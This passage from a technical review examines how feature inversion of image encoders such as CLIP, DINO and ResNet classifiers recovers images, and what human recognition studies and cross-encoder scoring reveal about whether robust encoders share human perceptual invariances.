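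Shirahama, Yanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, object that decoders of this kind include no check that the output's embedding is close to the one they received. They tested this on RCDM, a decoder trained on the features of a ResNet-50 classifier. They generated three pictures for each of 15 photographs and passed them back through the classifier. Most of the squared distances from the target were in the hundreds. For comparison, the average squared distance was 716 between two of the 15 photographs and 171 between two of ten similar photographs of elephants. Only 22 of the 45 generated pictures came within 200 of their target, a rough limit that Shirahama and colleagues set for images that look alike. Many of the pictures were plausible and had the right layout but showed the wrong kind of dog, bird or food.

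Their own method steers Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, without a text prompt. At each of 1,000 steps, the program estimates what the finished picture will look like, encodes that estimate and computes the squared distance between the encoding and the target. It then uses the gradient of this distance to adjust the noise that the generator is about to remove. Because the early steps settle the layout, the program repeats this correction 1,000 times at each of the first five steps and eight times at each later step. Each picture requires about 13,000 corrections, which took almost two and a half hours on a consumer graphics card.

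With the ResNet-50 classifier, most of the squared distances fell to single digits. Shirahama and colleagues also applied the method to a clean CLIP encoder whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers. They made three runs for each of the 15 photographs and kept the image that came closest to the target at any point in the run.

| Pictures compared in CLIP's embedding | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| Two different photographs, average | 6.77 |
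| Two similar photographs of elephants, average | 1.40 |
| Reference and best recovered image | 0.023 to 0.147 |

Even the worst of the 45 matches was therefore separated by less than a ninth of the squared distance between two similar photographs. The distances are unscaled, so they can't be converted into the cosine similarities that Croce and colleagues report. A small difference in how the program rescales an image accounts for about 0.011, nearly half the best match's distance.

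The three runs for a photograph gave fairly similar images, even though each started from different random noise. These starting points varied far more than the faintly speckled grey images used to start the plain search, so the agreement is good evidence that the embedding determines the main content.

The generator's own contribution becomes visible towards the end of a run. The final picture usually looked much like the best one but contained more detail, which moved it away from both the target embedding and the appearance of the reference. The generator had kept adding detail after the embedding provided no further information. Anyone who looked only at the final picture would have mistaken some of this detail for information from CLIP.

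### The dog with the wrong legs

One reference image showed a dog sitting outdoors with something green around its neck. The recovered images appeared to show the same type of dog, with the green object and trees in the background, but the dog's legs and tail were badly formed. Shirahama and colleagues conclude that the output of CLIP's encoder depends little on an object's anatomical structure.

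The measured distances support part of this conclusion, because CLIP placed these dogs closer to the reference than it places two similar photographs of elephants to each other, whatever caused the malformed legs. A generator trained on ordinary pictures should also tend to produce dogs with normal anatomy, so the malformed legs, like the extra flamingos, seem to have appeared despite the prior.

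However, image generators of that period often drew malformed limbs even without steering. Steering can also damage a picture, and with another encoder it left large black areas. To rule out these causes, one could generate dogs without a target embedding and count the faulty legs. A more direct test, like the one for mirror flips, would be to repair only the legs in a recovered image and measure how far the embedding moves.

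A plausible reason for CLIP to ignore such faults is that detecting them would hardly help it match pictures with captions. Captions like "a dog on the grass" almost never mention that the legs are attached in the right places, and nearly every dog in the training photographs has normal legs. The same reasoning applies to any structure that is always correct in photographs.

Comparing encoders with the same generator removes some of the uncertainty, because the prior stays the same. When Shirahama and colleagues inverted the ResNet-50 classifier, the green object on the dog's neck disappeared, and in one photograph the red of a roof appeared on a car. Inverting a more accurate vision-transformer classifier recovered objects in greater detail, including something around the dog's neck, but the main object tended to fill the picture at the expense of its surroundings. CLIP kept more of the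 surroundings. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because most of the transformer's training photographs show one prominent object near the centre.

### Reconstructors trained on photographs

A trained reconstructor, like the decoders of Rojas-Gomez and colleagues, produces a picture without a search. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on 115,000 COCO photographs to invert SigLIP and SigLIP2, two close relatives of CLIP. Like the earlier decoders, these networks were trained to minimise squared pixel error.

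The reconstructor receives the full set of features from the encoder's last layer, not the single embedding that programs use to compare pictures. These features contain 768 numbers for each of 14 by 14 patches, or 150,528 in total, which is also the number of colour values in a 224 by 224 picture. Each patch's list is rescaled to length 1, which loses a little information. The counting argument that many images must share a CLIP embedding of 640 numbers doesn't apply to these features. A sharp reconstruction from them therefore doesn't show how much information survives in the final embedding.

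A reconstructor also returns only one picture for each input. When it is trained on squared error, the best picture to return is the average of all the pictures that could have produced that input. Suppose the two-pixel encoder returns the sum 1, and the training pictures with this sum are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) in equal numbers. The reconstructor learns to return (0.5, 0.5). With photographs, if the encoder ignored which way a spaniel faces, the reconstructor would return something like a double exposure of the dog facing both ways.

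Such blur can be a sign that several different images fit the features, but it doesn't show which ones. It may also mean that the reconstructor is too weak to use all the information in the features. Where one alternative is much more common in the training photographs, the average will look like that alternative and won't show the uncertainty. For example, grass will appear green in the reconstruction whether or not the features encode its colour.

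An average of several images that match the features may not match them itself, so re-encoding is particularly important for this method. Allakhverdov and colleagues embedded the original and reconstructed pictures with either CLIP or SigLIP2 and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. This checks whether the two pictures are similar according to the encoder used for the comparison, which differs from checking whether the reconstruction reproduces the features it was made from, especially when those features came from a different encoder.

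By this measure, reconstructions from SigLIP2 were significantly better than those from SigLIP at all four image sizes. The two encoders have similar architectures, but SigLIP was trained only to match pictures with texts. SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions, fill in hidden parts of pictures and keep its outputs consistent. Allakhverdov and colleagues conclude that training on image-based tasks preserves more information about the picture. However, the tasks were not the only difference, because SigLIP2 was trained on multilingual texts instead of English ones. CLIP was also trained only to match pictures with texts, so its patch features may have lost similar information.

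Their experiments on colour are less open to the objection about green grass. They took pairs of pictures that differed only in having red and blue swapped, and looked for a single 768 by 768 matrix Q that would turn the features of every patch in the first picture into those of the second. They required Q to preserve lengths and angles, and to restore the original features when applied twice, just as swapping red and blue twice restores the original picture. When they applied Q to the features of a new photograph, the reconstructor produced a picture with red and blue swapped. A reconstructor that filled in typical colours would have kept the sky blue, so the features must have carried the colour.

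### What CLIP keeps under different priors

The methods differ in what they can add to a picture or remove from it, and in whether anyone checked the result.

| Method | Target | What the prior can add or hide | Match checked by re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | Layers of a classifier | Hides fine texture, softens edges | Yes, for every layer |
| Altered copies (Kazemi and colleagues) | CLIP embeddings of texts | Hides the encoder's response to shifts, rotations and colour changes | By D'Orazio and colleagues, against the captions |
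| Implicit representation (D’Orazio and colleagues) | CLIP embeddings of texts and pictures | Adds layout and colours from the starting picture | For texts, with no figures for pictures |
| Trained generator (unCLIP, RCDM) | CLIP embeddings, classifier features | Adds typical details, hides unnatural matches | Not by the decoder; for RCDM, by Shirahama and colleagues |
| Steered generator (Shirahama and colleagues) | CLIP embeddings, classifier features | Adds detail late in the run, may distort objects | Yes, for every picture |
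| Trained reconstructor (Allakhverdov and colleagues) | Patch features of CLIP's relatives | Averages the alternatives, adds typical colours | With CLIP or SigLIP2 as judge |

For a photograph's embedding, the most informative comparison is between the steered generator and the plain search through a robust CLIP encoder. The plain search uses almost no prior, but adversarial training has altered its encoder. The steered generator uses the clean encoder but relies on a strong prior. Since the two methods have different weaknesses, a feature that both recover probably comes from the embedding.

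Both methods recover the main subject and its colours. One example is the green object around the dog's neck, which a generator would not be expected to add on its own. A woman's red hair also returned, as did the impression of a cluttered background. Since the clean encoder's embedding contains subjects and colours too, adversarial training is unlikely to be why robust CLIP records them. Both methods also recover the general setting, though the evidence from the steered generator is 15 photographs that Shirahama and colleagues described by eye.

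The results are less consistent about how the parts of a picture fit together. Robust CLIP recovers the overall structure of a photograph, while the steered generator produces a dog with misplaced legs, and the search from a text prompt swaps the sizes of a dog and a kitten. These results are compatible if CLIP records roughly where things are but not the finer relations between them. The differences could also come from the methods, since the text prompt never specified a layout and the generator may have misplaced the legs on its own.

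Inversion has so far recovered small lettering only from robust CLIP. Its absence elsewhere would prove little, since total variation smooths small letters away and early versions of Stable Diffusion drew text badly. A fairer test would use a generator that can draw legible text. If it reproduced the words on a sign from a clean CLIP embedding, and produced different words when the sign in the reference changed, the lettering could not have come from adversarial training or from what the generator had learned about typical signs.

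## Whether people and other models find the matched images alike

Most of the judgements so far about what a recovered image shows have come from the researchers who made it. They know the reference image, and people see a spaniel in a blur more easily if they expect one. In other experiments, researchers have shown recovered images to participants with no stake in the result, or passed them to networks that were not used to make them.

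### Metamers

Two lights are metamers if they differ physically but look the same. The eye reduces a light's spectrum to the responses of three kinds of cone cell, so many different spectra produce the same responses, and a mixture of red and green light can look just like pure yellow. Feature inversion produces a similar pair for an encoder, because the recovered image and the reference have different pixels but nearly the same embedding. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) calls such images model metamers and uses them to test whether a network is insensitive to the same differences as people are.

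If a network has the same invariances as people, people should recognise its metamers. If its output stays the same when a picture is mirrored, its metamers of a spaniel include a mirrored spaniel, which anyone can recognise. If the output also stays the same when someone cuts the picture into small squares and shuffles them, the metamers include a jumble of fur and grass in which people may no longer see a dog.

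Failing this test shows that the network is insensitive to something that matters to people, but passing shows much less. Feather and colleagues point out that a network returning its input unchanged would pass, because its only metamer of a picture is the picture itself, yet it would explain nothing about how people recognise objects.

In the classical test for metamers, people try to tell two stimuli apart. Feather and colleagues considered this too strict here because people can tell pictures apart by differences that don't matter for recognising objects, and most of the networks they tested had learned only to recognise objects. Instead, they asked participants to name what they saw. An image that fails this easier test would also fail the classical one, since people can tell an unrecognisable image from a photograph of a dog.

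Unrecognisable metamers and adversarial perturbations expose opposite faults, and a network can have either fault without the other. A collapsed encoder, which gives the same output for every image, is perfectly robust to adversarial perturbations, but all images are metamers for it. An encoder that returned every pixel but greatly amplified a few faint patterns would have no unrecognisable metamers, yet a tiny change to the image could change its output greatly.

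### The recognition experiment

For each reference, Feather and colleagues recorded all the activations at one stage of a network, then searched for an image that minimised

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A stands for the reference's activations and A′ for those of the current image. The search started from grey with random noise, whose standard deviation of 0.05 was nearly three times that of the noise in Croce and colleagues' recipe. It took 24,000 steps of limited length and used no image prior, because a prior would have hidden the differences that the experiment was meant to find.

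A metamer had to pass two checks before any participant saw it. First, its activations had to match the reference's much better than chance. Feather and colleagues measured the match with two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio, and compared each value with those for a million randomly chosen pairs of images. Second, the network had to assign the metamer to the same category as the reference. To run this check on networks that had learned without category labels, the researchers trained a simple classifier on top.

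The 400 references came from ImageNet, 25 for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle, chair and knife. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for another 300, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time. Each participant saw only one version of each image, the photograph or one metamer, so nobody could use a clear version to interpret a distorted one. The experiments ran online with about 20 participants each. These participants classified unaltered photographs at least as accurately as people in an earlier laboratory version of the task, who got 88.8 per cent right.

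Feather and colleagues first tested five networks trained on ImageNet, then five trained on larger collections, including CLIP. Metamers from the early stages mostly looked like the references, because those stages discard little. Participants' recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and was close to chance for the last stages of all ten networks, although the networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Embeddings come from such late stages. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and participants' wrong answers showed no consistent pattern.

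A poor search could have produced the same result, but the matches were generally close, with correlations near 1, and small differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people recognised. If two images have the same activations at one stage of a feedforward network, later stages cannot recover the difference between them because they receive the same input for both.

Four networks trained without category labels, by learning to give similar outputs for different views of the same photograph, had late metamers that were about as hard to recognise, so labels were not the cause either. DINO wasn't one of the four, but it was trained in a similar way, and the noise that Croce and colleagues recovered from clean DINO is consistent with this result. Metamers from two networks trained to recognise spoken words also became harder to recognise in later layers. People choosing among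 793 words could rarely identify the right one from the late metamers, which sounded like noise.

Feather and colleagues also tested whether the ordinary networks' metamers were hard to recognise because those networks rely on texture. They used two networks trained on photographs with artificially altered textures, which is known to make networks rely more on shape. These networks' metamers were no easier to recognise than those of the ordinary networks. A preference for shape alone therefore does not seem to make a network's metamers recognisable, which weakens the support that Croce and colleagues drew from robust networks' preference for shape.

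### A partial gain from adversarial training

Feather and colleagues then tested five adversarially trained networks, versions of ResNet-50 and AlexNet from the same line of work as Engstrom and colleagues' inversions. People recognised each network's late metamers more often than those of its ordinary version. The effect of training type was large, with a partial eta squared (the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside) of at least 0.85. Control networks trained on random perturbations of the same size did not show the same benefit, so the gain comes from choosing the perturbations adversarially.

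Even so, people recognised metamers from the late layers of every robust network less well than photographs. The task also makes the metamers seem more recognisable than they are, because a participant who sees only a brown shape on four legs can rule out most of the 16 categories.

In the same study, Feather and colleagues compared this gain with the effect of an image prior by adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's roughness penalty when they generated metamers from an ordinary AlexNet. Participants recognised these smoother metamers more often than the plain ones, but less often than metamers made without a penalty from the adversarially trained AlexNet. The penalty also made the matches worse. At its strongest setting, only 2 of 400 metamers from the network's first layer passed the checks, so the researchers used weaker settings for the early layers. Smoothness thus accounts for some of the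 difference between noise and a recognisable picture, but adversarial training has an effect beyond smoothing.

Across 26 vision networks, the more robust networks tended to have metamers that were easier to recognise, with a rank correlation of 0.73. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.) But most of this correlation came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and could have arisen by chance.

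Two variants of AlexNet show more clearly that equally robust models can differ in how recognisable their metamers are. One blurs its activations slightly before discarding some of them, which reduces aliasing. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the first visual area of the brain and adds noise to their responses during training. Both were more robust than the ordinary AlexNet, by about the same amount, but people found the metamers of the version with less aliasing much easier to recognise. That improvement was mostly at the intermediate stages, with little at the final ones.

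How well a network handled other unfamiliar images, such as corrupted photographs and line drawings, also did not predict how recognizable its metamers were. A widely used score for how well a network predicts brain activity did not predict this either. Three of the first five networks had ranked first, second and fourth on that score. A network's other successes are therefore poor evidence that it ignores only what people ignore, so this has to be tested with the metamers themselves.

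The images recovered from the TeCoA version of CLIP were sharper than those from the FARE version. TeCoA's greater robustness now seems a less likely reason for this, because among networks that have all had some adversarial training, further robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognisable.

### What one network ignores and others don't

People may fail to recognise a metamer because networks in general discard information that human vision uses, or because this particular network discards information that almost every other recogniser uses. Feather and colleagues separated these possibilities by showing each network's metamers to all the others. A second network that discarded everything the first discards would respond to the metamer as it does to the reference, so if it fails to recognise the metamer, it must use some information that the first discards.

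Other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of the ordinary ResNet-50 and of networks trained without labels. They recognised metamers from the adversarially trained versions significantly more often. Across 219 stages of many vision networks, other networks' accuracy on a stage's metamers correlated strongly with human participants' accuracy. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement between networks and people comes from idiosyncratic invariances, which are specific to one network and not needed for the task.

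Adversarial training seems mainly to remove invariances that other networks don't share, since those networks recognised the new metamers more often than the old ones. If the training had instead replaced some odd invariances with others that happen to make pictures look more natural to people, other networks would have had as much trouble with the new metamers as with the old ones.

Human vision might have idiosyncratic invariances too. Each person might see a dog in some images that look like noise to everyone else. Nobody can search for such images, because the search requires access to a network's weights and activations, and we have no equivalent access to a brain. Feather and colleagues reply that different forms of adversarial training and a reduction in aliasing both weakened the networks' idiosyncratic invariances, so a recognition system need not have them to the same degree. That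 is a good reason to regard them as a fault that engineers can reduce, but it doesn't establish how many such invariances people have.

They also raise the possibility that the brain recognises a dog in any pose without mapping two poses to the same activity. It could represent the animal and its pose separately, so that one part of the activity stays constant while another changes. Human vision would then recognise objects reliably while discarding little information, whereas a network trained on a single task isn't trained to keep information the task doesn't require. This would make the comparison between people and networks less direct.

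### Matching an image to its reference

Asking people to name the object in a recovered image is a coarse test, because they would still choose "dog" if a robust encoder returned a poodle for a spaniel. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare the recovered images with the reference images, which also works for pictures that belong to no familiar category.

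They used two kinds of survey. In the first, participants saw a recovered image and chose whether it looked more like the reference or more like the random noise from which the search had started. This is a two-alternative forced choice, but its scores mean something different from those in the tests on BAPPS and NIGHTS. Random answers would still score 50 per cent, but if the recovered image looks like noise, people will reliably choose the noise and the score will fall towards zero.

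In the second survey, participants matched each recovered image to one of three references, so guessing would be correct about 33 per cent of the time. A harder version for ImageNet photographs used three references that people had previously judged to be very similar. Three participants completed each survey, which covered 100 images. Nanda and colleagues inverted the layer just before the final classification, without an image prior.

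| Network trained on ImageNet | Reference chosen over noise | Right one of three | Right one of three similar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 96.0% | 87.8% |
| Adversarially trained VGG-16 | 95.5% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.3% | 38.4% | not tested |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 33.3% | not tested |
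| Ordinary VGG-16 | 0.0% | 34.0% | not tested |

The difference between the two kinds of training is almost as large as it could be. Even the 5.3 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-50 appears to come from one person. Assuming the reported spread of 7.54 is a standard deviation across the three participants, it fits the average of 5.33 only if one of them chose the reference 16 per cent of the time and the other two never did.

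These scores look much better than the partial gain Feather and colleagues found, though both groups tested a ResNet-50 trained against perturbations of length up to 3. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. Nanda and colleagues' participants had the reference in front of them, and in the first survey any trace of the reference's colours or outlines in the matched image was enough for them to prefer it to random noise. Feather and colleagues' participants had 300 milliseconds to name an object they had never seen clearly. A person may well be able to match an unclear image to the right photograph without being able to name what it shows.

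The harder matching task is the most informative of the three because participants needed some detail to succeed, and could not rely on telling a dog from a bridge. They still matched 97.1 per cent of the robust ResNet-50's images correctly, which supports the view that a robust embedding records more than the category. The result doesn't show that people find the two images alike in a strict sense, since the nearest of three pictures can still look very different from the image it is matched to.

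### Robust networks that fail

Adversarial training doesn't always have this effect. Nanda and colleagues repeated the surveys with networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten categories. Participants thought the result looked more like the reference than like random noise in 98.7 per cent of cases for a DenseNet-121, 96.0 per cent for a ResNet-18 and 82.0 per cent for an Inception network, but only 38.8 per cent for a VGG-16. In the matching survey, they were right 55.4 per cent of the time for the VGG-16, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing, so its results still bore some resemblance to the references.

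Weaker robustness cannot explain this, because the VGG-16 classified 48.4 per cent of pictures correctly under attack and the ResNet-18 classified 50.9 per cent. Their accuracy on unaltered pictures was also nearly the same. The VGG-16 trained on ImageNet did as well as the others, so the outcome seems to depend on the combination of architecture and training pictures. A less successful search for matching images could also contribute. Nanda and colleagues describe the activations of recovered and reference images as very similar but, unlike Feather and colleagues, give no figures for the match.

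To compare many more networks, they replaced the participants with LPIPS, a perceptual metric that Zhang and colleagues built from the activations of image classifiers and tuned on human judgements. For each recovered image, they checked whether LPIPS placed it nearer to the reference or to the starting noise. On CIFAR-10, LPIPS ranked the four robust networks in the same order as people did. On ImageNet, it separated robust from ordinary networks but ranked the robust ones differently, with VGG-16 first and ResNet-50 second. It also matched recovered images to the reference far less often than people did. For the robust ResNet-50, the rates were 53.6 per cent for LPIPS and 99.5 per cent for people. LPIPS scores are therefore useful for finding large differences between networks, but are a poor guide to how often people would match the recovered image to the reference.

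With that caution, the automated tests suggest that details of the training matter a great deal. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 76.5 per cent when its training pictures had also been flipped, rotated and recoloured, and 30.0 per cent when they had not. Ordinary networks stayed at or near zero even with stronger alterations. On ImageNet, Nanda and colleagues used a form of adversarial training that takes less computation. It allowed a change of 4 steps out of 255 in each colour value, the limit that Croce and colleagues also used. The ResNet-18 then scored 13.0 per cent with the usual alterations, and the ResNet-50 scored zero with or without them. So a network trained adversarially with the same limit as the robust CLIP encoders can still return images that LPIPS places closer to noise.

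The best results on CIFAR-10 came from combining adversarial perturbations with label-free training that teaches a model to represent different views of a photograph similarly. In the early and middle parts of training, this combination did better than the best adversarially trained classifier. The robust DINO encoder combines similar methods, but it received adversarial training only at the end.

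Another experiment used pure noise as the reference. Participants judged which of two noise images a recovered image looked more like. With the weaker of two kinds of noise, they chose the reference in 70.7 per cent of cases for the robust ResNet-50 and 28.7 per cent for the robust ResNet-18. With the stronger kind, the figures were 93.6 and 65.1 per cent. The robust ResNet-50 thus preserves visible properties such as overall brightness or contrast, even for images unlike its training photographs. A network that merely returned a typical picture for each category could not do this.

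### Three losses and three verdicts

Before this work, researchers disagreed about whether the late layers of ordinary networks preserve anything that people would recognise. Searches without an image prior had returned noise, while searches with one had returned interpretable pictures. Nanda and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the loss. They write it as

‖g(x̂) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x)‖ + λ·R(x̂),

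where g gives the activations, x is the reference, x̂ is the current image and λ sets the weight of the extra term R. If R is zero, the search looks only for a match. A second choice of R favours legible pictures. In the reported results, this was a requirement that the match survive small changes of colour, scale and angle, much like the altered copies that Kazemi and colleagues used. The third choice is new:

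R(x̂) = −LPIPS(x̂, x).

Because of the minus sign, the search lowers its loss by increasing the perceptual distance from the reference. It therefore favors an image that has the same activations as the reference but looks as different from it as possible.

The two-pixel encoder shows why the search method can change whether a matched image looks like the reference. The encoder returns the sum of the pixel values, and the reference is (0.8, 0.2). A plain search from (0.5, 0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), which looks much like the reference. A search that also maximizes distance from the reference moves along the line of images whose pixels sum to 1 until it reaches (0, 1), where the brighter side has become the darker one. Both results match the reference's encoding exactly, and the plain search ended at the similar image because it started nearby.

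Nanda and colleagues scored all three kinds of image with LPIPS. The table gives the percentage of recovered images that scored as closer to the reference than to the starting noise.

| Network | No extra term | Favouring legible images | Pushing away from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet | 51.0 | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Robust ResNet-18, ImageNet | 42.0 | 46.8 | 0.3 |
| Robust VGG-16, ImageNet | 55.5 | 55.5 | 11.0 |
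| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.0 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| Robust VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 41.4 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 1.3 |

The term that favours legible images hides failures. It raises the robust VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from near zero to 41.4 per cent, and even ordinary networks appear to preserve something. The term that pushes the image away has the opposite effect, and no robust network scores above 14 per cent with it. The robust ResNet-50 falls further, to 3.5 per cent, when the search starts from much fainter noise.

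If these last results hold, they matter more for interpreting feature inversion than any score from the plain search. Even when a search on a robust encoder starts from a grey image and produces a spaniel, the encoder may give the same embedding to images that look nothing like a spaniel, and an optimiser can find those images if its objective favours them.

The evidence has two weaknesses, though. First, the search tried to increase LPIPS distance, and the same distance was used to measure its success. LPIPS is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, so the search could in principle have raised the distance with faint patterns that people would hardly notice. The examples that Nanda and colleagues print do look nothing like the references, even for the robust ResNet-50, but they surveyed people only about images from the plain search. Second, the search balances matching against looking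 different, so it can accept a slightly worse match if that raises the LPIPS distance enough. Without measurements of how closely the images match, one can't tell how much of the effect this explains. Feather and colleagues saw the same trade-off with their smoothness penalty. Showing the images to people, and keeping only those that pass a check against random pairs, would settle both points.

Nanda and colleagues recommend the plain search for comparing networks. The legible version is built to favor natural-looking pictures, and the version that pushes the image away gives nearly every network a score close to zero, so neither separates good networks from bad ones well. Their recommendation is sensible for ranking networks. A stronger claim is that an encoder treats as the same only what people treat as the same. A single close match that looks entirely different would be a counterexample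 to that claim, so a search designed to find one is a more demanding test of it.

### Encoders that score each other's images

No such surveys exist for the robust CLIP and DINO encoders. Croce and colleagues instead used encoders other than the one they had inverted to measure how similar each recovered image is to its reference. This is a reasonable substitute because Feather and colleagues found a close relation between recognition by people and by other networks. However, Feather and colleagues averaged over many networks and tested recognition as a choice among categories, whereas Croce and colleagues used cosine similarity and five encoders from only two families.

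They recovered images from the 100 COCO photographs with each of the five encoders, then used all five to compute the recovered images' average similarity to the references. The table's rows show which encoder they inverted, and its columns show which encoder they used for scoring.

| Inverted encoder | Clean CLIP | TeCoA CLIP | FARE CLIP | Clean DINO | FARE DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CLIP | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
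| TeCoA CLIP | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| FARE CLIP | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Clean DINO | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| FARE DINO | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The scores on the diagonal, where an encoder measures the images made with it, only confirm that the search succeeded. The rest of the first row shows that other encoders find little similarity between the clean CLIP matches and the photograph. Clean CLIP gives the noise a similarity of 0.99, but clean DINO gives it 0.07 and robust DINO 0.09. For the recognisable pictures made with the two robust CLIP encoders, clean DINO gives 0.43 and 0.49, and robust DINO gives 0.53 and 0.65.

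These comparisons across families are the most informative, because the two CLIP encoders trained with FARE and TeCoA both descend from the clean one and may share its peculiarities. In the other direction, images from robust DINO also score higher than those from clean DINO with every CLIP encoder. If each encoder's score for its own images is left out, every robust encoder's images score higher than every clean encoder's in all five columns. Clean CLIP and clean DINO thus each ignore things the other is sensitive to, which Feather and colleagues call idiosyncratic invariances. Adversarial training reduces this disagreement in both families.

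TeCoA's extra sharpness seems to bring its images closer to the originals. Both DINO encoders, which are unrelated to CLIP, score the TeCoA images as more similar to the references than the FARE images, by 0.49 to 0.43 and by 0.65 to 0.53. Clean CLIP scores the FARE images higher, by 0.70 to 0.64, but this is expected because FARE trains its encoder to match clean CLIP.

The TeCoA encoder gives the noise images from clean CLIP a score of 0.64 and those from clean DINO 0.66, while FARE CLIP gives the same two sets 0.34 and 0.30. The TeCoA column therefore does not fit Croce and colleagues' summary that robust encoders consistently assign low scores to images from clean encoders.

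A possible reason is that the TeCoA encoder gives high similarities to almost any pair of images. Its training compares images only with category names. If all image embeddings acquire a large shared component that is about equally similar to every name, classification suffers little, so training does little to remove it. FARE penalises any such drift from the original embeddings. If the shared component made up 0.6 of the squared length of every TeCoA embedding, two unrelated images would have a similarity of 0.6, and a score of 0.64 would mean that the remaining components have a similarity of only (0.64 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.1. The score of 0.82 for robust DINO's images would correspond to 0.55. On this scale, the TeCoA column would look much like the FARE column.

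The value of 0.6 is made up for the example. Croce and colleagues report no similarities for unrelated images, so the table can't show whether 0.64 is high or low for the TeCoA encoder. That score may be ordinary for unrelated images, or the noise may share something with the photographs that this encoder registers. For the same reason, the table can't show whether DINO's 0.43 for the FARE images is a strong resemblance or a modest one. Readers can compare scores within a column, but not between columns.

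Comparing random pairs, as Feather and colleagues did, would provide the missing baseline for the similarity scores, and the images for it already exist. One could use an encoder to compare each of the 100 recovered images with all 100 references, not just its own. The scores for the 99 wrong references would show what similarity to expect by chance. One could also count how often the right reference scores highest, which would happen 1 per cent of the time by chance. If the right photograph scored highest far more often than that when the TeCoA encoder was used on clean CLIP's noise, the noise would contain something that both encoders use.

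The table also shows that inverting a robust encoder reveals only a limited amount about the clean one. The FARE encoder imitates clean CLIP on photographs, but clean CLIP gives FARE's inverted images an average similarity of only 0.70 to their references. That is a distance d of about 0.55, compared with 0.1 for the noise. The noise is therefore more than five times closer for clean CLIP, although a person would call the FARE image a good likeness and the noise no likeness at all. Some of the FARE images' distance may come from faint leftover patterns to which clean CLIP responds strongly. Whatever the cause, the recognisable images belong to the robust encoder's same-embedding sets and not to clean CLIP's.

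## What a match does and does not show about perceptual similarity

From the images they recovered with a robust CLIP encoder, Croce and colleagues infer that its similarity captures what a picture shows and ignores other aspects, as people do. They don't spell out the steps, but the inference seems to need all of these:

1. The recovered images have the same embedding as the reference image.
2. They are representative of the images that have this embedding.
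3. They differ from the reference only in ways that people disregard.
4. The encoder's similarity therefore resembles human similarity.

Croce and colleagues state the conclusion tentatively, and they leave it to future work to establish which types of perceptual similarity robust encoders capture.

### How close a match must be

No recovered image has exactly the reference's embedding. The robust encoders' average similarity of at least 0.995 corresponds to a distance d of about 0.07 or less. Whether that distance is small depends on how far apart each encoder places ordinary pictures.

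Suppose a recovered image 0.07 away from the reference replaced it in a two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) test. By the triangle inequality, the distance to each candidate would change by at most 0.07, so the encoder's choice could change only if the two distances had differed by less than 0.14. Candidates at 0.30 and 0.50 would keep their order, but candidates at 0.30 and 0.35 might not.

Real photographs would provide a better yardstick. In another experiment, Croce and colleagues used their encoders to find a photograph's nearest neighbour among 15,000 others from COCO. If a recovered image is closer to the reference than any of those photographs, the encoder treats the two as the same for most practical purposes. But if a quite different photograph is just as close, a similarity of 0.995 is little evidence that the encoder does so.

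### Representative of what?

Nanda and colleagues use a strict definition of agreement, under which a network shares people's invariances for a given picture only if all the images it gives the same embedding as that picture look alike to people. Examples can't prove this, because the next image might be an exception, but a single exception disproves it. They searched for matches that look unlike the reference and seem to have found many, even for robust classifiers.

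A weaker claim, that most images in the set resemble the reference, allows for a few exceptions but is probably false too, because an image drawn at random from the set would probably be static. If 20 recovered images were random draws and none was upside down, one could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that upside-down images make up less than 14 per cent of the set, however large the set is. But the recovered images aren't a random sample, because the optimiser starts every run from almost the same grey.

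Someone searching a collection of photographs, however, needs to know whether other photographs with about the same embedding look like the reference, and static matters little for that. Feature inversion doesn't sample those photographs either, because its objective doesn't favour photographs.

The best reply is that a legible result must come mainly from the encoder, since the objective doesn't favour legible pictures. Engstrom and colleagues started from photographs of other subjects as well as from noise, and with a robust network the image consistently came to resemble the reference. Nanda and colleagues found that the starting image had no significant effect on their measurements. If large parts of the set of matching images looked unlike the reference and were easy to reach, some of these searches should have ended there.

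The evidence therefore supports only the claim that matches resemble the reference when a plain search finds them from ordinary starting points. That is enough to compare two encoders, but not to predict how an encoder will treat an image designed to fool it.

### What people disregard depends on the task

The small shifts and mirror flips that Croce and colleagues saw across seeds don't matter in many photographs, but they do in others. A flip makes a shop sign hard to read, puts traffic on the wrong side of the road, and makes the heart in a chest X-ray appear on the wrong side. Shifting a whole picture by a few pixels is usually harmless, but shifting one object relative to another can put a football over the goal line or change the time on a clock.

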